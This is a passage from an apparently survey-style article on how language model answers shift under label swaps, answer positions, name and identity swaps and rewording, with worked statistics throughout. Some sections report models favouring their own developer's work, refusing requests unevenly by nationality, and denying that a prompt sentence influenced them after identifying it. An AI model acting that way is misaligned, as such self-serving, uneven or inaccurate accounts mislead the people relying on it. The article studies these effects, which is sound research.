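p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p₊ is the probability of endorsing the act when the favoured word or position means endorsement, and p₋ is the probability when it means rejection. The pull toward that word or position has size m, in units of stance. Answers change from rejection to endorsement over a range of width s, so a small s means a decisive model. In log-odds, the swap-averaged estimate is θ/s and the label-swap residual is m/s.

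With m = 0.2, the gap between the two answers is:

| Stance θ | Gap for a hesitant model (s = 0.2) | Gap for a decisive model (s = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04 | 0.00 |

The pull is the same in every row, but it is noticeable only near θ = 0. So a test made up only of questions where a model strongly favors one answer would make that model look unbiased.

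For this reason, a small average bias means something different for each of three configurations. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a strong pull would have shown, and its fitted word pull was only −0.03 (interval −0.12 to +0.09, so a moderate pull is still possible). Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas, which, according to the fit, explains why its bias was small despite a sizable pull toward "no". Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the dilemmas provide little evidence about its pull.

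Huang also used the fitted curve for Haiku 4.5 to predict its average bias on ten new dilemmas before looking at its answers. The predicted word pull was −0.44, and the observed pull was −0.49. For position, the predicted value was −0.37 and the observed value was −0.32. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, assuming the old average of −0.33 would have been more accurate. The curve describes averages reasonably well, but users can't yet rely on it to predict how much a particular answer will shift.

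### What reasoning changed

The models often did no reasoning even when asked to reason more. At the "low" setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, Sonnet 5 on 99.1% and Luna on 60.5%. Comparing settings can therefore show no effect simply because the model didn't reason.

When models did reason at length, their largest biases shrank. Scores on the ordinary flip test moved from −0.91 to −0.22 for Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 for Opus 5. Other biases persisted. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's position pull shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word pull stayed at about −0.15. Huang ran that configuration roughly two weeks after the others, and Sonnet 4.6's behaviour had changed over the summer under the same model name, so reasoning may not explain all of the reduction in position pull.

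Luna's score on the ordinary flip test barely changed across the three reasoning settings (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Someone who ran only the flip test would have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang's last method avoids answer codes. Huang prompts the model to state in its own words the single course of action it would take, without a yes, a no or a letter. A separate model then reads the reply and, without judging the dilemma itself, records which course the first model chose or that it made no clear commitment.

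Neither evasive replies nor transcriber bias was a serious problem. Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 configurations and had transcribers from two model families read them. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and in all 159 disagreements, one transcriber found a decision and the other found none. Swapping the order of the transcriber's options reversed none of 2,257 decisions.

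In the median configuration, the transcribed decisions correlated at 0.87 with the numerical ratings, and they correlated equally well with the balanced binary answers. This is good evidence that the three methods measure much the same stance, but a bias in the stance itself would still appear in all three. Free text also requires two calls per answer and returns a decision rather than a probability.

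### Reversing which letter means "correct"

In Huang's experiments, a label pull mostly shifts the level of a model's answers. It can also change their order. Zhu and Zhang discovered this in the first version of their study of partly finished arithmetic solutions. They ranked four solutions to each problem by the model's probability that each would end in the correct answer, then reversed which letter meant "correct" and ranked them again. The median correlation between the two rankings was −0.632, so reversing the letters tended to reverse the ranking. (Another comparison they report between the two labellings gave +0.21, so the disagreement is more certain than the reversal.)

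Simple checks would have missed the fault. All 1,494 successful replies were a single A or B, split almost evenly (734 to 760). The median probability moved by only 0.023, within the limit Zhu and Zhang had set.

The pull differed between correct and incorrect solutions, with a median residual of +0.53 for correct ones and −0.25 for incorrect ones. A constant pull would have shifted every solution's log-odds equally and left the ranking unchanged, but an unequal pull can change the ranking. Suppose a correct solution would lead an incorrect one by 0.50 in log-odds without any label effect. Under one labelling, the pull widens the lead by 0.53 + 0.25 = 0.78, to 1.28. Under the other, it reduces the lead by 0.78, which puts the incorrect solution ahead by 0.28. A researcher who used only the first labelling would conclude that the model is much better at judging arithmetic than it is.

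Averaging the two labellings restores the lead of 0.50, but it removes only the first-order part of the bias. For example, if answering in letters made the model rate wrong solutions too highly under both labellings, the average would still contain that error. A different pair of labels or a free-text answer might reveal it.

### Is the judgment lost or only misreported?

When new instructions change a model's answer, they may have changed its judgment, or the model may have formed the same judgment and expressed it badly. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, examined the internals of open models to distinguish these cases. They asked the models whether a proposed answer was correct, then either changed the instructions so that "No" meant correct or asked whether the answer was incorrect.

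The researchers measured how well the models' verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four changes of this kind lowered the average score from about 0.79 to 0.66. A simple predictor trained to read the judgment from the model's hidden state failed in much the same way. The researchers then compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions and found that most of the differences lay along a few directions, typically about eight. After they removed those directions from the predictor, it scored 0.78 when "No" meant correct and 0.80 on the negated question, compared with 0.62 and 0.67 for the models' own verdicts.

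These models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, therefore still contained the information needed for a good judgment when their verdicts were wrong. That fits Huang's finding that stance and wording effects can be separated. A predictor can find information that a model doesn't use, but pushing the hidden state along the predictor's original direction shifted the models' verdicts the expected way, which is the best evidence that they did use it.

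### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice options have no affirmative role, so the main surface effects are those of label and position. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) moved the correct answer to one fixed position throughout a test, and the models' accuracy varied widely depending on the position. But if the options always run from A to D, moving an answer changes both its letter and its position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used the same method and found that some models avoided D, but this method can't show whether they avoided the letter or the last position.

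Crossing the two factors solves this. Suppose a model gives these probabilities that project X will finish before Y:

| Label of X | X listed first | X listed second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The pull toward the letter A is 0.07, half the difference between the row means, and the pull toward first place is 0.05, half the difference between the column means. An ordinary swap keeps A at the top, so it compares only 0.72 with 0.48 and gives a residual of 0.12, the sum of the two pulls. If the model instead had a pull toward A and an equal pull toward second place, the two would cancel in an ordinary swap and the bias would appear only in a different layout.

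Worked examples in a prompt can make a model prefer a particular answer position. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) tested thirteen open models on 1,000 four-option questions made of random words, with the "correct" answers chosen at random, so guessing would score about 25%. With five worked examples in the prompt, every model averaged at least 40% and some exceeded 95%, because the test moved the correct answer to the same position in the examples and in the question. This shows how easily a model can appear to know answers when it is following the layout of the examples. Copying the examples is a sensible way to answer a meaningless question, so the high scores aren't evidence of a fixed preference for any letter. When the researchers replaced the letters with identical dashes and had the models write out the full answer, several scores fell close to 25%, though some stayed near 50%.

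A model that grades answers can also be biased by the mix of labels in its examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose examples were mostly marked "Yes" had an acceptance rate 29.5 percentage points higher than that of human raters on one dataset and 19.5 points higher on another. With balanced or mostly "No" examples, its rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. Only one set of examples was mostly "Yes", so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

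The usual remedy for position bias is to vary the position of the correct option and average the results. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a biology benchmark, puts the correct option in every position and combines the results, which turns 2,710 questions into 9,010. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompting models to reason, by adding "Let's think step by step", reduced position bias in almost all the models it tested. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trains models to choose the same option regardless of order.

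Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, correct the probabilities without swapping. They take about 100 questions in which each answer is correct equally often, find the mean log probability that the model gives each label, and subtract it from that label's log probability on new questions. If the means are −1.2 for "yes" and −0.4 for "no", the correction raises the log probability of "yes" by 0.8 relative to "no" on every new question. The correction raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama3.1-8B from 59% to 88% on one set of reading questions, but made almost no difference to accuracy on four-option subject questions.

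Unlike a label swap, the correction requires questions with known answers. It also has to be measured again for each use. A correction measured on one model or prompt format kept at least 80% of its benefit on another only 10% of the time. For corrections applied to a different dataset, the figure was 22%.

### Judges that compare two answers

Order bias has become much smaller in general-purpose judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave 15 judges pairs of answers, then swapped the two answers in each pair. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they resent the identical prompt from the share that changed after the swap. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five models from 2026.

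All eight of the cheaper decision models tested were still biased. Jev's excess was 8 points, and the highest was 24. The prompt told every judge to ignore the order, so an instruction is not enough to remove the bias. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes it. This doubled the cost and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

Verdicts given with low probability changed most often, as Huang's curve predicts. Lukassen and colleagues tested decision models with irrelevant cues, including order. Across most of these cues, 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

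### Labels that carry a meaning

A label swap is a fair test only if the labels are arbitrary, but many systems use meaningful labels such as "escalate" and "hold", each with a written definition. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested whether open decision models followed the definitions or the names. They wrote a set of support tickets with routing rules that appeared only in the definitions. Replacing the meaningful names with A and B raised accuracy by 15 percentage points.

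This happened because the software gave three of the four models each option's name followed by its definition, but gave the fourth only the definition. When the researchers removed the names from the input, the first three models gave exactly the same answers whatever the options were called. When they added names that contradicted the definitions to the fourth model's input, its accuracy fell from 85% to 23%. A user can check for this effect by making two calls with the same definitions but different names.

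### A label-swap protocol

The following procedure tests a yes-or-no verdict. It needs no ground truth.

1. Write two opposite questions, such as "Will X finish before Y?" and "Will Y finish before X?" Check that exactly one of them must have the answer yes. If a tie is possible, say how to count it.
2. Choose two arbitrary labels. Write eight prompts that combine the two questions, the two meanings of the labels and the two printed orders, and change nothing else.
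3. Measure the noise floor and use it to fix the number of runs. With n one-letter replies to each prompt, the standard error of each score for a single question is at most 1/√(8n), which is 0.11 for ten replies and 0.05 for fifty.
4. Run every prompt in a fresh conversation and alternate the versions.
5. Count the unreadable replies separately for each version before leaving any out. For Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning, Huang's strict software could read between 44% and 78% of the replies, depending on the version. All but one of the 2,400 failures were proper answers with unexpected punctuation or bold type.
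6. Record whether each remaining reply affirms or denies, and calculate the stance, verdict attachment, label pull and position pull from the eight averages.
7. Repeat the test with a second pair of labels, with plain yes and no, and with a freshly worded pair of opposite questions. Compare a sample of the results with free-text answers.

For a choice between two named options, four prompts are enough, as in the table for projects X and Y. If the model returns probabilities, the analyst can average them directly.

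The stance is the score to use for the decision. In the eight-prompt example it was −0.20, which corresponds to endorsing the act 40% of the time. The other three scores show how much the result from a single prompt could have differed from that. To describe a model in general, a tester needs many different questions, including some on which the model is nearly undecided.

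## Experiments that swap names and identities

A model that favours a particular company will favour that company whether it is labelled A or B, so swapping the letters can't expose the bias. To find it, testers have to swap the companies themselves and keep the rest of the case the same.

### One dispute, two companies

Suppose a company called Alder sues another called Birch over a late delivery. Someone asks a model how likely the plaintiff is to win, then swaps the two names throughout the text, so that Birch sues Alder over the same delivery with the same contract and evidence.

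| Version | Chance that the plaintiff wins | Chance that Alder wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alder sues Birch | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Birch sues Alder | 0.54 | 0.46 |

As in a label swap, the average of the plaintiff's two estimated chances, 0.60, estimates the strength of the claim, and half the difference between them, 0.06, measures the bias toward Alder. A fund that pays for lawsuits with at least a 60% chance of success would back Alder's claim, at 0.66, and reject Birch's identical claim, at 0.54.

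This calculation needs an extra assumption, because a name, unlike a letter, may be informative. If Alder is a real firm that usually wins such cases, 0.66 could be the right answer when it sues. Swapping the names is a fair test only if they carry no relevant information, or if every relevant fact is swapped too, including the firms' court records. Swapping every relevant fact is hard with famous companies, because a model may still rely on what it learned about them in training. Invented names avoid this problem, but they can't reveal favouritism toward real companies.

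### Gender edits and harmless paraphrases

Replacing "he" with "she" may change a model's answer only because it changes the wording, even when the identity is irrelevant. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent effect of identity comes from this general sensitivity to wording.

One study took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and left out those where the patient's gender mattered clinically. It made two edited versions of each question, one with the patient's gender swapped and one with a single sentence paraphrased. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 then answered all the versions.

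| Model size | Answers changed by the gender swap | Answers changed by the paraphrase | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Swapping gender changed the smaller model's diagnoses on about seven more questions than paraphrasing did, an excess of 0.8 percentage points that is consistent with chance. Without the paraphrases for comparison, a researcher might have reported that gender changes one in seven of that model's diagnoses. The larger model changed its diagnoses less often overall, but its excess was bigger, at about 13 questions, which is some evidence of a small gender effect.

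*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase about a patient's background to each case and uses deterministic decoding, so sampling noise can't explain a change in the triage level. But adding any phrase could still change the level, whatever the phrase says. Adding a neutral phrase of the same length as a control would help separate that effect from the effect of the patient's background.

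### Matching the control to the edit

Paraphrases that change more of the text also change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one triage question and from 5% to 13% on another. A one-word gender edit would therefore look harmless compared with a heavy paraphrase, and a long edit could look damaging compared with a very light one.

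They dealt with this by having GPT-5.2 paraphrase each text, with up to 50 attempts, until it had changed nearly the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. For example, one 58-token text comes from a woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one token, and the matched paraphrase replaces "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of how intense the ache is.

That example also shows a weakness of matching by length. A doctor might reasonably care more about the strength of the pain than about the patient's gender, so the supposedly harmless edit may matter. If paraphrases change the meaning, the control changes answers too much and can hide a real effect of identity. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the two edits, not as proof that gender has no effect.

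They also needed a finer measure than the flip rate. For each text, they compared the model's answer probabilities before the edit (P) and after it (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

The sums run over the possible answers. The result is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is 0.021, although the answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues subtracted the paraphrase's divergence from the targeted edit's divergence on the same text, then tested whether the average difference was above zero. This keeps a text on which the model is unstable under any edit from counting as evidence of bias.

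They applied the method to MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no triage questions. An earlier study had used the dataset to argue that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. The reanalysis tested four edits (swapping gender, removing gender, adding hesitant language and adding colourful language) on two Llama 3.1 models, using five measures for each question, for a total of 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a significant effect.

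The count of 120 overstates the number of separate findings. There were 24 combinations of edit, question and model, each measured in five ways, and the five positive results came from only two of those combinations. With 100 texts and a strict correction, the tests could also have missed modest effects. They could detect large ones, such as when swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's answers to "Is this patient male?"

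Resampling the same prompt would have been a much weaker control than paraphrasing it. The edit changed answers more than resampling did in 14 of the 24 combinations, but 12 of those 14 effects did not hold up in the comparison with paraphrases. Two of the 12 were gender swaps on the larger model. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference.

### A small pull that always goes the same way

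These tests compare how much answers change, so they can't show whether the changes hurt one group. Suppose a lender uses a model to judge 1,000 applications. Harmless paraphrases change 20 decisions, ten in the applicant's favour and ten against. Changing the applicants from men to women also changes 20 decisions, all against the applicant. The flip rate is 2% in both cases, so these tests would not distinguish the gender edit from a paraphrase. Yet the gender edit removes 20 loans, while the paraphrases leave the total unchanged. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all 20 would go the same way about twice in a million trials.

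Signed regression tests for this kind of pattern. Yang and colleagues used it on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Two Qwen3 models had to choose the person's profession. For each biography, let Δ be the log-odds of "professor" after a gender swap minus the log-odds after a matched paraphrase. Let d be +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man. The regression is

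Δ = βd + error,

and its estimate of β is the average of d × Δ. Suppose Δ is −0.8 and −0.3 for two people who became women, and +0.6 and +0.3 for two who became men. Then β is (−0.8 − 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.3)/4 = −0.5. Random changes would mostly cancel.

The actual estimates were −0.52 for Qwen3-8B and −0.49 for Qwen3-32B, far beyond what chance could produce. But the share of answers that flipped was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher with the gender swap than with the paraphrase. The models were so confident about most biographies that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed their answers. If a model were undecided about a biography, the same shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 0.50 to 0.38.

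The direction of this effect is clear, but it may not be an error. Although gender carried no information within the balanced sample, most nurses outside it are women, so a model that didn't know the sample was balanced could reasonably treat gender as weak evidence.

The distinction between size and direction also matters for another of Yang and colleagues' null results. They reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person, and compared 14 demographic profiles with a white man aged 60. Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" were on average 1.00 higher for a Black person, enough to raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, and 0.69 to 0.89 higher for the three other racial groups. None of the 14 differences passed the size tests. However, these averages are signed, so shifts in opposite directions have already cancelled, and they need to be compared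 with the signed average for paraphrases. A shift of 1.00 would suggest a systematic preference if harmless rewording raised and lowered the log-odds equally often, but race would explain none of it if rewording also raised them by about 1.00.

Yang and colleagues ran signed tests on race and pain treatment. Only one of the 12 was significant, and that effect disappeared when they used the matched paraphrase as the control. But with 50 cases, the tests could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the biographies.

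Direction tests have the opposite weakness, because they can flag shifts too small to matter. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one field at a time, such as gender or education, in the profiles of simulated survey respondents. It divides the average signed shift by the spread of the shifts and, separately, by the spread of real people's answers. If the average shift is 0.02 and the spread of the shifts is 0.01, the first ratio is 2, which looks very large. If real people's answers have a spread of 1, the second ratio is only 0.02.

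A tester who runs both kinds of test on a name swap can read the results together:

| Larger than the effect of paraphrases? | Consistent direction? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The name systematically favours one side |
| Yes | No | The name matters, but in different ways in different cases |
| No | Yes | A small bias that adds up over many cases |
| No | No | No evidence of anything beyond ordinary sensitivity |

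### Exchanging nationalities

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested whether swapping two parties' nationalities changes which requests models refuse. They wrote 576 requests in which a user wants to gain power at nobody's expense, reduce someone else's power, or take power from someone. In one, a recent graduate asks how to become the sole official in charge of a national archive's terms, which contributors currently decide by vote. Each request gives the user one nationality and the other party another, and a second version swaps them. The researchers sent the requests to 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, with reasoning switched off, and recorded the refusals.

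Let b be the number of requests that a model refuses only after the swap, and c the number it refuses only before it. The direction of disagreement is (b − c)/(b + c). With b = 24 and c = 16, it is 0.20. The measure excludes requests that get the same verdict in both versions, so a model whose verdicts rarely change can still score 1 or −1 if its few changes all go one way.

Opposite biases in two models would cancel in an average, so Martorell and colleagues also averaged the absolute values. Even random changes give an absolute value above zero on average (about 0.25 for ten changes, for example), so they subtracted the value expected by chance.

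To check the method, the researchers swapped pairs of neutral countries from a pool that includes Peru and Jordan. This changes the same kind of words in the same places, so it acts as a matched control. The excess over chance was −0.004 (interval −0.04 to 0.04) for these swaps and 0.14 (0.09 to 0.19) for swaps between the US side and the China side. They detected no such excess in a further 192 requests that models might refuse for reasons unrelated to power.

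Overall refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between the US and China sides, but the totals hid differences between types of request. When a user wanted to reduce a party's power, the odds of refusal were 17% lower if that party was from the US or one of its allies. Models were also less likely to help Americans take power from others, and more likely to help them gain it when nobody lost. American and Chinese models differed in the same direction, so bias toward the developer's country doesn't explain the pattern.

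These results concern refusals, not estimates, and a model could help both sides equally and still overrate one side's chances. The countries' names may also carry information, since the China-aligned countries are poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than the US-aligned ones. The neutral pairs can't rule out that the model is reacting to those traits.

### Names, credentials and framing

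In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared name swaps with two other kinds of edit. They tested 11 models using their framework, ICE-Guard, which covers ten areas such as hiring, lending and medicine.

| Edit | Example | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "James Smith" becomes "Jamal Washington" | 2.2% |
| Credential | JP Morgan's top analyst becomes a retail investor's blog | 5.8% |
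| Framing | "95% survived" becomes "5% died" | 5.0% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models now react more to credentials and framing than to names. But about 5% of decisions changed in their control pairs, which differed only in punctuation or a synonym, so the average effects of credentials and framing are hard to tell from noise. The clear exception is finance, where credentials changed 22.6% of decisions and framing changed 20.4%. Names changed fewer decisions than punctuation and synonyms did, which is odd and suggests that the control pairs were a poor match for the name swaps.

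The finance result on credentials is also the hardest to call a bias. In the example, the analyst and the blog both rate a share a strong buy. The swap changes the evidence along with the name, and a professional analyst's rating may well be better evidence than an anonymous blogger's, so changing "buy" to "hold" could be sensible.

A flip rate ignores the direction of the changes, so the low rate for names doesn't show that the models treated people equally. That rate represents roughly 24 changed decisions out of 1,100. If 18 of the 24 had gone against the same group, a sign test would have given a p-value of about 0.02.

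Basu and Chakraborty also tested a setup in which the model only extracted the facts of a case and a fixed rule made the decision. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's flip rate from 6.0% to 1.7% but raised GPT-5.2's from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because GPT-5.2 extracted the facts inconsistently.

### The developer's name on the work

When language models grade each other's writing, the relevant identity is often the developer's. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten blog posts and then judge all 30. The judges saw the posts without names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names. Across the three named versions, each model's posts appeared once under every name, so averaging the results by name cancels out differences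 in quality.

Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's lowered them. As a judge, Gemini gave its own posts 45% of its votes when they had no name, 11% when they carried its own name and 51% when they carried Claude's. The names shifted votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted ratings of specific qualities by at most 12. The judges could read the posts, so the names should have added very little. With only ten titles, the exact figures are uncertain.

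A model may favour a developer because it is the model's own or because it has a good reputation. Testers can separate the two by changing the judge's identity instead of the candidate's. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) did this with a line in the system instructions that told the model either its true identity or a false one. On a scale from 0 to 1, ChatGPT-4o's preference for GPT over Gemini was 0.94 with its true identity and 0.002 with a false one. Gemini's reputation was the same in both cases, so the preference followed the identity in the instructions.

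The effect seems smaller in some newer models, although the tasks are different. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models read the same post, with the name of one of six AI companies or no name attached, and then estimate the probability that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not change their estimates when the company was OpenAI. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) gave 13 models signed partiality scores for how they treat controversies about their own developers. All 13 scores leaned toward the model's own company, from +0.183 for Grok 4.20 to +0.017 for Llama 4 Maverick, whose interval included zero. GPT-5.5 scored +0.031, with an interval just above zero.

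### When a clean swap is impossible

AI engineers and accountants do different work for different pay, so swapping their job titles changes more than the label. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore used real wages as ground truth to compare such jobs. They grouped US-dollar salary records by occupation code, place, industry and full-time status, then sampled AI and non-AI job titles equally within each group. For each title, they calculated the percentage by which a model's salary estimate exceeded the real wage.

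Suppose a model estimates $115,000 for an AI job that pays $100,000, and $94,500 for a matched job that pays $90,000. It overestimates the AI job by 15% and the other by 5%, so the extra overestimate for AI is 10 percentage points. Measuring each error as a percentage of actual pay accounts for AI jobs paying more. The extra overestimate averaged 10.3 points for four proprietary models and 4.2 for open-weight ones. Among the proprietary models, it was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.0) and smallest for Grok 4.1 Fast (4.9).

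The evidence depends on how closely the jobs are matched and how accurate the salary records are. An AI job might be more senior than another job in the same group, and if the records lag behind the market, estimates of fast-rising AI salaries would look too high.

Trabelsi and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions about what to study, where to work and what to invest in. The proprietary models included AI in 88% of their top-five lists and usually put it first or second. This result is weaker evidence of bias, because AI may often be a good recommendation and there was no correct list to compare with.

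### Pushing in both directions

A model can treat two groups equally until a user expresses a preference. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing three versions of each moral choice. One had no added pressure, and the other two had matched sentences pushing toward opposite groups, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group or the other.

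Suppose a model saves group A half the time and group B half the time when the prompt favours neither. Adding a sentence in favour of A raises A's share to 60%, while the matching sentence for B raises B's share to 80%. In log-odds, these shifts are 0.41 and 1.39, so the shift toward B is larger by 0.98. An ordinary name swap, with neither sentence in the prompt, would show no difference between the groups.

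This pattern was common when Blandfort and colleagues tested five model families on choices about whom to save and on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. Among conditions with no detectable preference at the start, 44% of the rescue choices and 39% of the BBQ conditions showed a significant difference between the two directions (43% and 29% after correction for multiple testing). The added sentences shifted choices by 15.0 and 17.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 and 1.7 points when the researchers reran the original prompts.

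Some prompts shifted choices away from the group they favoured. In one rescue choice between five young people and six old ones, DeepSeek normally saved the old group, which was larger. When the prompt favoured the old, it saved the young in six of eight runs. Across the rescue choices, 18% of significant effects ran against the prompt. If a test used prompts favouring only one group, researchers could mistake such a reaction for a fixed preference.

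Asking the model about its reasons helped little. In 78% of the backfired trials that were followed up, the model correctly identified the sentence meant to influence it, then denied that the sentence had made any difference.

### English reworded and English translated

The language of a question can also act as an identity, because it often reveals where a user comes from. Comparing languages raises the same problem as swapping gender, since a translation changes much more than the language. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) measured how much stereotype scores change when English items are merely reworded, mostly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back.

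The score compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, with 0.5 meaning no preference. Ten open models averaged 0.536 in English. Their average dropped by 0.030 in Hindi and 0.007 in Spanish. Rewording the English typically moved the average by 0.008, so the Spanish drop was no larger than the typical change from rewording.

Kumar tested whether translation shifted estimates in a consistent direction by pairing each translated item with its English original. If language made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so Kumar flipped the signs at random 20,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as large as the real one. In Hindi, Korean and Swahili, the signed drop clearly exceeded the effect of rewording. The absolute gap did so only in Hindi and Swahili. Kumar also added artificial shifts of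 known size to measure the test's sensitivity. With about 360 items, the test detected 94% of shifts of 0.06 but only 19% of shifts of 0.02, so a null result is weak evidence against a small shift.

A lower average doesn't make a model less biased either. If a model scores 0.6 on two English items, and 0.9 and 0.1 on their translations, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while both preferences become stronger. Kumar found signs of something similar. Translated items generally scored about as far from 0.5 as English items, but the pattern across items was different. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording and at only 0.23 with its score after translation.

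## Whether robust answers are more accurate, and what training changes

Anyone can test a model's consistency by rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes, even if the question has no answer key, such as whether insects are conscious. If consistent models also tend to give better answers, consistency could serve as a proxy for quality on such questions, and developers could train models to be consistent.

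### An experiment with reworded critiques

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Caspar Oesterheld described a small test of this idea. Models served as judges, rating critiques of conceptual arguments from 0 to 1. Oesterheld had models reword critiques slightly, approved 398 of the rewrites by hand, and ran each judge 20 to 40 times on every version. He measured a judge's competence by how well it ranked pairs of critiques in the right order.

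Measuring its consistency was harder. Two average ratings differ a little by chance even if the wording has no effect, so the squared difference between them overstates the real effect. Oesterheld subtracts the part that chance would produce. If X and Y are the average ratings of the two versions over n runs each, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the individual ratings, then

inconsistency = (X − Y)² − (v₁ + v₂)/n.

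With a standard deviation of 0.10 and 20 runs, the correction is 0.001. Without it, chance alone would look like a wording effect of about 0.03.

A judge that gives every critique nearly the same rating would look very consistent. Some of the prompts encouraged this, because all their worked examples had low ratings. Oesterheld therefore divides the squared change in ratings by the variance of the judge's ratings across the dataset. Suppose one judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20 and change by 0.02 after a rewrite, while another's have a standard deviation of 0.02 and change by 0.01. The scores are 0.01 and 0.25, so the second judge counts as far less consistent, even though its ratings changed less.

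The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and ranking errors. A positive value means that more consistent judges ranked the critiques better.

| What varied | Number of judges | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| The prompt and temperature, with GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| The prompt and temperature, with Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

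The first result excludes a Qwen3 model that was about ten times as inconsistent as any other. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19 but barely changes the rank correlation, from 0.36 to 0.35. As with the forecasters, general ability could also explain this result.

The GPT-5 Nano experiment avoids that problem by keeping the model fixed. It is also closer to what a developer would do, because choosing the most consistent of many prompts is a crude form of training. Noisy measurements probably made the relation look weaker than it is. The Haiku 3 result is weak evidence either way, because the developer retired the model before Oesterheld could collect all the data.

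### What a correlation says about one answer

A correlation of 0.24 between consistency and accuracy is little help in choosing between two prompts. If the two are jointly normal, the more consistent prompt is also the more accurate one with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which is 58%. For a choice between two models, where the correlation is 0.38, the probability is 62%.

A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models does not show that a given model's stable answers are more accurate than its unstable ones. Suppose model A gives stable answers to 90 of 100 questions and model B to 60. A is right 80% of the time and B 60%, whether or not the answer is stable. The more consistent model is more accurate, but B's stable answers are no more likely to be right than its unstable ones. The correlation between coherence and accuracy among forecasters has the same limitation.

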